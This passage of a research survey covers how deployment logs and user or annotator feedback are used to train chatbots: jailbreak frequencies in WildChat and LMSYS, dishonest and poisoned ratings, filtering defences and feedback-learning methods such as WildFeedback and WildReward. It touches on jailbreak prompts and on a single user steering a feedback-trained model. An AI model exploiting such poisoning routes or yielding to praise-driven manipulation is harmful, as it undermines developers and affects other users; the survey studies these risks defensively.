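Users who attack a chatbot on their own initiative are far more numerous, but their attacks are often repetitive too. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of ones circulating online. They counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent prompts, and 211 people used the most common of these a total of 3,903 times. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* found that 37.4% of the hostile or toxic messages it counted in the LMSYS conversations were exact repeats of earlier ones.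 As with ordinary requests, a log therefore contains far fewer different attacks than total attacks.

In the study of the LMSYS conversations, jailbreaks were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up as the conversation went on. This suggests that people plan jailbreaks in advance but become abusive out of frustration. At least one of the study's two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages, but many of these asked for toxic content or merely contained a suspicious phrase. After correcting for errors in a narrower set of flags, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant, a category that includes jailbreaks and sexual coercion as well as abuse.

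Some users want help with a real crime or political operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Unlike a crowdworker, who can succeed by getting the model to write an offensive sentence, a fraudster needs an answer that works. The cases show a wider range of aims than the 2022 attacks, but they are only the ones Anthropic detected and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

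Standard tests of harmful requests may not resemble this misuse either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the prompts in two popular tests with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, partly because most real queries are harmless. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but the researchers knew of no large public collection of them.

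### Why hostile prompts can help but hostile ratings do harm

In supervised fine-tuning, what a model learns from a harmful request depends on the response paired with it. The developer can pair the request with a refusal, and training then makes the refusal more likely. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a dataset that contains 82,728 harmful prompts based on tactics that real users had tried, each paired with a refusal, and 78,710 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Without harmless examples of this kind, a model could learn to refuse anything that looks suspicious, including a novelist's question about a murder.

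Hostile prompts can also produce preference pairs. Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to make the model misbehave, but Anthropic asked them to report honestly which of two answers was more harmful. It treated the other answer as the better one and trained a reward model on these pairs. It then used the reward model to pick the least harmful of 16 answers and, separately, to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Both methods made Anthropic's largest model harder to attack than prompting it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Picking from 16 answers worked partly because it favoured evasive ones.

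Real users' hostile messages can also improve moderation. Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 flagged messages from each of five categories in LMSYS-Chat-1M, had GPT-4 explain what was wrong with each message, and fine-tuned a small version of Vicuna on the explanations. On a test of deliberately difficult messages, the model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71.

A dishonest rating is a false judgement, so it gives the developer no correct label to learn from. The damage depends on how the false ratings are distributed. Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and one rater in ten always reports the opposite of their real opinion. A will then win (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 82%, of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still scores higher.

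A person's ratings are more dangerous when they are concentrated on one subject. If only 20 of a dataset's 100,000 ratings concern a particular subject, a person who supplied 15 of them could largely determine what the model learns about it while contributing only 0.015% of the data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on small open models that a single ordinary user can alter a feedback-trained model's behaviour for everyone.

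Dishonest ratings are harder to count than harmful requests because a thumbs-up doesn't show why the user gave it. The text of a conversation sometimes reveals the motive. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found users praising a model to encourage it to perform harmful tasks.

Paid annotators have other reasons to be dishonest. Some may click at random to finish sooner, and others may have taken the job to do harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 contractors had access to Claude without some of its safeguards. Outside vendors vetted them, often too weakly to stop a malicious applicant. Anthropic concluded that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. This doesn't show how many contractors misused their access, but the weak vetting is a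 reason not to trust a judgement simply because the developer paid for it.

### Defences

The first defence is to filter the data, but when harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier can flag more safe requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier Iris performs as well as it did in its test. It would catch 7,860 of the 10,000 harmful requests, and could also flag up to 49,500 of the 990,000 safe ones. A developer who deleted everything it flagged could lose about six safe requests for every harmful one removed. Ovalle and colleagues recommend that developers choose the threshold for flagging using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

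Deleting a whole conversation loses a prompt that could be useful for safety training. A developer can instead keep the prompt, discard the user's rating and obtain a new answer. Developers can also filter by user rather than by message, as Xu and colleagues did after classing about 30% of their chatbot's conversations as adversarial or toxic.

Another defence is to limit how much any one person can influence training, both overall and on a single subject. This works poorly if people can easily open extra accounts, and WildChat did not require an account. Paid datasets need limits too. Anthropic's 50 busiest red-teamers supplied an average of about 1.6% of the attacks each, whereas the average WildChat user supplied about 0.0005% of the conversations. One dishonest worker could therefore do more damage than one dishonest user, although the developer can trace and remove the worker's judgements.

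Developers can also have trusted annotators judge the answers again. This is expensive, but they don't need to check everything. In a trial for ToxicChat, using a classifier to filter out the prompts that looked safest missed only one of 48 toxic prompts and cut labelling work by about 60%. Language models can also do some of the labelling. Ovalle and colleagues used a jury of models, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. At that level of agreement, a jury could help decide which ratings people should check, but letting it override human ratings would be risky.

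## Can a model learn from what users say next?

Few users press a rating button, but many react to an answer in their next message. These reactions are implicit feedback that the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to write, because they are already in the deployment log. However, it is hard to work out which messages contain a judgement and what answer would have satisfied the user.

### Five kinds of reaction

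Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a vegetarian dinner that takes under half an hour, and the chatbot suggests a mushroom risotto made with chicken stock. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions to chatbots' answers into five types. The table gives an invented example of each, with the number of cases the researchers found in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

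| Type | What the user might write next | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |
| Rephrasing | "I want a quick dinner with no meat or fish in it." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error | "That isn't vegetarian." | 13 |
| Correcting the error | "Chicken stock isn't vegetarian. Use vegetable stock." | 18 |
| Asking for clarification | "How long does it take in total?" | 24 |

The 101 cases came from 77 of 223 conversations, so about a third contained feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these remarks explicit because they refer directly to the answer. But the user doesn't give a rating, so a developer still has to infer one.

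Some types of follow-up are more useful than others. A correction shows what to change, while a complaint such as "that isn't vegetarian" only marks the answer as bad. When a user rephrases a request, the chatbot's second answer may be better than its first, so the two can form a preference pair. A request for clarification suggests that the answer was incomplete rather than wrong. Praise is rare, probably because, unlike a complaint, it can't get the user a better answer.

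Feedback was more than twice as common in this sample as in a set of chatbot conversations from 2019. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. However, Hancock and colleagues collected the 2019 conversations from crowdworkers, who had no personal need for a good answer. The increase may therefore be due as much to people's reasons for talking to the chatbot as to how good it was.

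Training on these reactions depends on an assumption, which *UPSHIFT* (2026) writes as an inequality. If R is the user's satisfaction with an answer, then for messages that contain feedback,

average of (R of the next answer − R of the previous answer) > 0.

People intervene to get an answer they will like more, and on average they get one. An intervention can still fail in any one conversation, because the model may misunderstand the feedback or the user may be moving on to the next part of the task.

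Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search for feedback. In the sample they had labelled by hand, it found 58 of the 101 real cases and wrongly flagged another 76 passages. They then ran it on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 answers that users had apparently praised. A human evaluator preferred the new models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. This is weak evidence for the value of praise, because the original models had only been pretrained and almost any collection of reasonable answers might have improved them.

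### WildFeedback: from complaints to preference pairs

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used complaints from WildChat and compared the result with a stronger baseline. They had GPT-4 label each user message using a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers".

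The answer that drew the complaint became the rejected answer in a preference pair. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer, following the summary and an instruction to keep the answer safe. In a second version of the dataset, the small model being trained wrote both answers and saw the summary only when writing the preferred one. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so Shi and colleagues discarded pairs whose preferred answer didn't fit the user's wishes. The full dataset has 20,281 pairs.

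They fine-tuned three small models on the preferred answers and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces an answer's score with β × log(p(new) / p(old)), the same quantity that OpenAI used to limit InstructGPT's drift. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the gap is

d = β × [log(p(new, A) / p(old, A)) − log(p(new, B) / p(old, B))].

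Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A four times as probable and B a quarter as probable. The gap is then 0.1 × (1.39 + 1.39), or 0.28, and the formula gives A a 57% chance of winning. The penalty is −log of that chance, which falls as the chance rises, so training keeps raising A's probability relative to B's.

The baseline was UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with prompts from instruction collections and judgements from GPT-4. Shi and colleagues used the same models to generate new answers for it, so the preferred answers in both datasets came from the same models. One test, AlpacaEval 2, uses a judge model to compare each answer with a reference model's and corrects the score for the judge's bias toward long answers. The small model Phi 3 won 24.3% of these comparisons before training, 34.9% after training on WildFeedback with GPT-4's answers, and 32.5% after the equivalent training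 on UltraFeedback. Qwen 2 did slightly better with UltraFeedback (40.6%) than with WildFeedback (39.4%). Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on users' complaints.

Shi and colleagues argued that ordinary benchmarks miss what users want, so they also built a test from 540 prompts by people whose conversations were not in the training data. GPT-4 judged the answers with and without a checklist summarising what the user wanted. LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons without the checklist and 50.8% with it. The checklist should make GPT-4 a better judge, but GPT-4 had also written the preferred training answers from similar summaries, which gave the WildFeedback model an advantage on this test.

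### WildReward: a score from the user's reaction

A preference pair teaches the model about one conversation, whereas a reward model can also score answers to requests that nobody has complained about. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels: clear rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers removed the neutral messages and numbered the other levels from 1 to 4, leaving about 186,000 labelled answers.

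They trained the reward model by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. Each probability is a yes-or-no prediction, like predicting a heart in Meta's experiment, so the method doesn't need pairs.

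Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for these cases, and it corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. They then tested the smaller of their two reward models with and without the corrections. With them, the model preferred the refusal for 90.4% of harmful requests, up from 28.5%. But it preferred the helpful answer for only 72.0% of harmless requests, down from 97.0%. Paid annotators might help, since they can deliberately supply examples of both harmful requests that should be refused and harmless ones that should be answered.

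The larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, did best where a wrong answer could have the more attractive style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, it chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. On RewardBench, an older test, it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%.

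Peng and colleagues then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair for DPO. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers. When Llama wrote all the answers before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. Scoring answers that the model writes during training therefore seems to help much more than scoring answers it wrote beforehand.

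Not all the labels came from users' reactions, though. When a user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the quality of the answer instead, and to label a good answer as positive or a poor one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so an unknown share of the "user feedback" is the model's own assessment of the answers.

### Rewriting the answer with the user's history

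In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta introduced Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a pair of methods that also take into account who is giving the feedback. They summarised each WildChat user's past conversations as a short description of that person's preferences. When a message contained feedback, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote its answer accordingly. They then used DPO to train the model on preference pairs of rewritten and original answers, together with the description of the user.

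The other method covers requests that drew no feedback. For each one, Llama generated 64 answers, and an existing reward model selected the best and worst based on a description of the user. Both methods could have taught Llama to give different answers to different people, which matters because users' preferences differ. GPT-4o's summaries suggested that, of 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones.

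In the main test, OpenAI's o3 read the past conversations of 100 users and judged whether each user would prefer a new answer or ChatGPT's original one. The important baseline is a model trained on rewrites that Llama produced without seeing the feedback.

| Model | Wins against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
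| Trained on rewrites with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Feedback accounts for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on the users' own conversations, and for half a point on AlpacaEval 2. Giving the feedback-trained model a description of the user at test time raised its win rate to 54.9%. In a small study, ten human judges preferred its answers to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time.

These gains also depended on a filter. Jin and colleagues kept a rewrite only if the reward model scored it at least as high as the original, and then applied a further quality check. Without filtering, the improvement on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. A conventional reward model could therefore reject rewrites that did what users had asked. Another weakness is that the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on GPT outputs, so the complaints in the dataset were about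 answers it no longer contained.

Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both found that it helps to have data from many people. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and got better reward models from the one with ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten who had each contributed many conversations. Deployment logs therefore have an advantage over datasets such as Anthropic HH, which come from far fewer people.

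### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a classifier, a reward model and rewritten answers. Their method, a form of self-distillation, has a model learn from its own predictions under better conditions. The model processes a logged answer twice, once with only the conversation that led up to it and once with the user's follow-up as well. Each token then receives a signal:

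signal = log [p(token, given the conversation and the follow-up) / p(token, given the conversation)].

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a 40% probability before seeing the objection and 4% after. The signal is the log of the ratio, log(4/40) or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 60% to 66%, its signal is about +0.1, so training makes it slightly more likely. The model therefore moves towards what it would have said had it seen the objection, while keeping the correct part of its answer.

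Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 conversations from the WildFeedback collection. The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after training on these conversations, and after training on the same number drawn at random from WildChat. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as word limits. The Arena-Hard column covers difficult maths and coding requests.

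| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| Conversations selected for feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

The gains are small, but they are better evidence that the follow-ups themselves contain something useful, because no stronger model wrote any new answers. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers instead halved its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9, partly because older and weaker models had written some of those answers.

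The method also mostly ignores messages that contain no feedback. When a user asked for an email and then typed "What is 27\*4?", the follow-up barely changed the model's predictions for the email, so it provided almost no training signal. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method doesn't distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. With simulated users, a model adopted a new writing style within 50 interactions and later reversed it when the user's preferences changed, so someone trying to make a model unsafe might not need many interactions either.

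How well self-distillation works depends heavily on what the follow-up contains. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on maths problems with two kinds of help. It answered 35.8% correctly on average with a critique that repeated its correct steps and replaced the wrong ones, but 30.6% with a complete reference solution, because a different derivation made even its correct steps look unlikely. There were only 30 test problems, and a language model wrote the critiques. Still, a user who points out one wrong line may give a more useful signal than a person who writes a whole new answer.

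### A less favourable result

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model learn, beyond the fact that the user complained. They first labelled the later user messages in 108 conversations by hand. Feedback was frequent, appearing in 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat and 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

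Training a model to repeat answers that users praised could make it more willing to help with harmful requests. In both logs, prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, apparently because some users praise a model for going along with improper requests. Refusals explained few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of answers whether or not users had complained.

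Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 20,000 new answers for each of three training sets. The first set used requests from random points in conversations. The second used requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, but GPT-4o-mini was not given the complaints. For the third, it was also given the original answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set. They also tried KTO, a method that learns directly from answers marked good or bad, using the logged answers that had drawn praise or complaints.

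They tested the models on MT-Bench's 80 short two-part questions, written by people, and on 500 longer requests from real users in WildBench. GPT-4 judged the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat data.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Logged answers, with KTO | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
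| New answers at random turns | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best models on MT-Bench but hurt performance on WildBench, where Mistral scored 31.8, compared with 56.2 with random turns. Choosing turns that had drawn complaints accounted for 4.5 points of that drop, and using what the complaints said accounted for the other 19.9. With LMSYS data, showing the complaint also lowered both models' WildBench scores, but on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral.

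### Why do the results conflict?

**Detection errors** are an obvious suspect. Four of the studies estimated how common feedback is in WildChat, and their answers are far apart.

| Study | What it counted | Who or what labelled it | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with several turns | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages | gpt-oss-120b | 18% |
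| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages, including repeated requests | GPT-4o | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | Second messages | Researchers | 88% |

The last figure comes from only 34 conversations, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The studies evidently disagree about what counts as feedback. Peng and colleagues told their labelling model to treat doubtful messages as neutral, while Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign of dissatisfaction.

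If two in five flagged messages contain no feedback, GPT-4o-mini will have rewritten many answers to fix problems that users never raised. Self-distillation also worked better on conversations selected for feedback than on random ones. But detection errors can't fully explain the results, because the same rewritten answers raised scores on MT-Bench and lowered them on WildBench.

Feedback adds less when the model writing the new answers is stronger. Most of the complaints in these logs concern models from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini presumably avoided many of their faults already. A reward model preferred its fresh answers, written without seeing the complaints, to the original ones about nine times in ten. In the reward model's comparisons, answers that used the complaint beat the fresh ones only 44% of the time on WildChat and 48% on LMSYS, even with the complaint in view.

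This helps to explain why WildFeedback did little better than UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers for both. It also means that users' reactions go out of date faster than their requests, because an old complaint still refers to the old answer. But having a stronger model write the answers doesn't explain why using the complaint lowered WildBench scores.

Judge models may be part of the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) created conversations with a known fault in each answer. Models that saw the user's feedback fixed the fault significantly more often than models that revised without it. But judge models often preferred the uncorrected answer when the fault could be fixed only with the feedback. This fits the WildFeedback result, in which the advantage over UltraFeedback grew once GPT-4 had a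 checklist of the user's wishes.

Judges of this kind will tend to undervalue feedback, so most of these benchmarks could understate the benefits. IFEval, which needs no judge, also shows a small gain from self-distillation. But GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and WildBench, so a general tendency to overlook corrections would have lowered the scores on both.

The kind of request does differ between the two benchmarks. WildBench prompts average about 500 tokens, and MT-Bench prompts about 90. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users spell out what they want, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. The same guesses could help with a short question that leaves much unsaid.

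This explanation is more convincing when we look at what follow-ups ask for. In the dinner example, the user might reply, "Could you make it vegan?" The user had asked only for a vegetarian meal, so this is a new request. A method that treats it as a complaint will mark a vegan recipe as the better answer to the original request. After enough examples like this, the model may start leaving cheese out of recipes for users who want it.

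In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by having Qwen3-8B split the follow-ups in Peng and colleagues' dataset into separate points and compare each with the original request. Only 19.4% of the points were things any proper answer had to get right, such as the vegetable stock. Another 42.9% were optional refinements, such as making the dish vegan, and 37.7% gave no reliable direction for improving the answer. A second model, Ministral3-14B, produced almost the same proportions. If they are roughly right, optional refinements outnumber faults by about two to one.

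Simulated users give more useful feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues found feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users, but in only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Results from simulations are therefore weaker evidence about learning from real users. This applies to Jin and colleagues' finding that pointing out errors in maths solutions improved a model's reasoning, and to most work on agents. The content of the reactions matters even in simulation. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), training on users' reactions as well as task completion raised average performance, but the gains came mostly in telecom tasks, where the reactions were most informative, and performance fell in some other domains.

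Li and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained one add-on to the model to avoid real faults by default. A second add-on reviews each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a refinement. With both, Ministral3-14B scored 69.7% on IFEval, up from 65.9% before training. With a single add-on trained on both faults and optional wishes, it scored 67.6%. Discarding the optional wishes gave 67.3%, so they were worth keeping as long as the model did not apply them to everyone.

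Removing the examples in which the right decision was to leave the answer alone had the largest effect. The score fell to 57.6%, well below that of the untrained model, apparently because the second add-on kept revising answers that already met the instructions. Liu and colleagues' rewritten answers also lacked such examples, since every one responded to an apparent complaint, and this probably explains much of the damage on WildBench. Developers who train on follow-ups need examples of answers that were already good enough, but these are hard to identify from logs because satisfied users seldom say so. In Peng and colleagues' sample, only about 1% of follow-ups were clearly positive.

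## What do users and paid workers stand to gain, and how careful are their judgements?

Suppose a chatbot tells someone how to fix a dripping tap. If the advice is wrong, the tap keeps dripping, so the user has good reason to notice. But the user has little reason to report it, because any improvement will come later and mostly benefit other people. A paid annotator comparing two answers to the same question earns money by choosing one, but has no tap to fix and may earn more by choosing quickly.

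### Few users rate answers

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers could rate every answer but gave only about 200 ratings in some 36,000 turns. Nam and colleagues think people have too little motivation to interrupt their work to rate answers. Xu and colleagues recorded more ratings for the public chatbot BlenderBot 3. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) gives figures for a public website where a language model comments on research papers.

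| System | Rated | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns | Not given | Not given |
| BlenderBot 3 | 4.8% of messages | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| AI paper reviewer | 2.5% of comments | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above the 0.1% for hearts at Meta. About 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated at least one message, so a fair number of people are willing to rate messages, but they seldom do.

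Those who rate are not a random sample. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people rate when something delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. Suppose that 80% of answers satisfy users, and that 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users click a thumb. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up is then

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.028 = 29%.

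A developer who took this 29% figure at face value would think that a fairly good system was failing most of the time. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the ratings alone, because a system that satisfied only 29% of users would produce the same mix if everyone were equally likely to rate. Similarly, BlenderBot 3 and the paper reviewer received more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, which could mean that most answers were good or that satisfied users were more likely to rate.

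Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways of correcting for this on simulated ratings, with GPT-4's scores standing in for true quality. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method weighted each topic by its share of all conversations and used rough prior knowledge of how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to leave a rating. Its error was 4 to 13 points, compared with 22 to 33 for similar methods without that knowledge. They suggest that companies can estimate these likelihoods from their feedback records. But those records don't show how many satisfied users stayed silent, so asking a random sample of users would be safer.

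Raters may also differ demographically from other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, of whom 63% were men and more than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34. But they recruited partly through AI forums and looked for people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show how raters compare with everyone else. They also describe an early incentive for feedback, a contest that ran until the end of 2022 in which OpenAI offered $500 in credits for its models to the people who sent the best reports of possible harms. A prize like this can attract a few detailed reports, but it doesn't make users more careful in their routine ratings.

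The meaning of a click can be unclear too. The paper reviewer's website had a "resolve" button for marking a comment as dealt with. Users pressed it on 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, apparently because many used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with. A developer who treated the button as a sign of approval would have rewarded the model for comments that users had voted down.

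### Careless clicks

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The quickest way to get back to work is to click either one. Suppose that 60% of users read both answers and choose the better one 80% of the time, while the rest click at random. The share of correct clicks is

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48 + 0.20 = 68%.

Random clickers, like a few dishonest raters, weaken the signal without reversing it. If five of these users judged the same pair, the majority would be right 81% of the time, about as often as one attentive user. But different users rarely type the same request and receive the same two answers, so a developer usually has only one vote on each pair.

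Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless users by comparing each person's choices across many requests. In their method, the two answers come from different models, and model A is better overall than model B. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive person would choose A's answer, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses with care. Then

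P(the user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses A 74% of the time, and one who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. A user who pays attention half the time and clicks at random otherwise chooses A 62% of the time.

The developer doesn't know how attentive each user is or how common attentive users are. The expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates both by alternating between them. In a simple version, every user is either fully attentive or fully random, and the developer starts by guessing that 60% are attentive. The algorithm calculates the probability that each user is attentive from their choices so far. With μ at 0.74, these are the results for three users who have each made 50 choices.

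| Times the user chose A | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 37 | 99.8% |
| 31 | 53% |
| 25 | 0.2% |

Averaging these probabilities over all users gives a new estimate of the share of attentive users, which replaces the guess of 60%. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates settle, and the developer drops the users who seem careless. The calculation uses only which model each user chose, not the text of the requests and answers, but it needs many choices per person. A user who chose A in four of five comparisons would have a 79% probability of being attentive, which leaves a lot of doubt.

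Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 with 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. The researchers then used DPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, either on everyone's choices or on those of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original. The last column is for users selected by their true attentiveness, which a developer could not know.

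| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All users | Filtered users | Selected by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering gained four to six points when one model was better than the other, but nothing when the two were equally good, because careful and careless users then both choose each model about half the time. A company using this method therefore has to show some people answers from a weaker model.

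A bigger concern is that the method treats unusual taste as carelessness. Its main form assumes that all attentive users would choose model A equally often, so someone who reads closely but likes model B's shorter answers will look like a random clicker, and the filter will remove that person's choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their requests into account. They based every simulated user's taste on the same reward model, so their experiment doesn't show how much this problem would matter with real people.

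### How annotators find work and what they earn

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a writer with the pseudonym Katya. After losing content marketing work to AI, she took a job with Mercor, which sells training data. An AI system interviewed her, and she had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client".

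The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor soon cancelled it. She then rated a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, judging how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The introductory meeting was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She had already lost one project, so she worked until she had to sleep. Workers have a reason to do as much as they can when a project might end suddenly, and tired people probably judge less carefully.

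One person's account can't show how common this is, but other reports describe similar pressures. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers in the United States. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), better-paid workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them could therefore do skilled work if they had time to do it well.

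Pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised to US residents on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance, these ranged from $24 to $300. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one. Actual earnings may be lower, because advertised rates leave out unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks. Higher pay can attract better-qualified people and give them more to lose if their work is poor, but workers paid only by the hour earn the same rate whether or not a judgement is correct.

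### Guidelines and test questions

Developers try to make annotators more careful by telling them how to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure behind a set of open reward models. For each pair of answers, a language model first suggests what the user probably wants and how to judge that particular pair. Annotators check and edit these notes before choosing an answer. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may also ask a model for help, but may not rely on it entirely.

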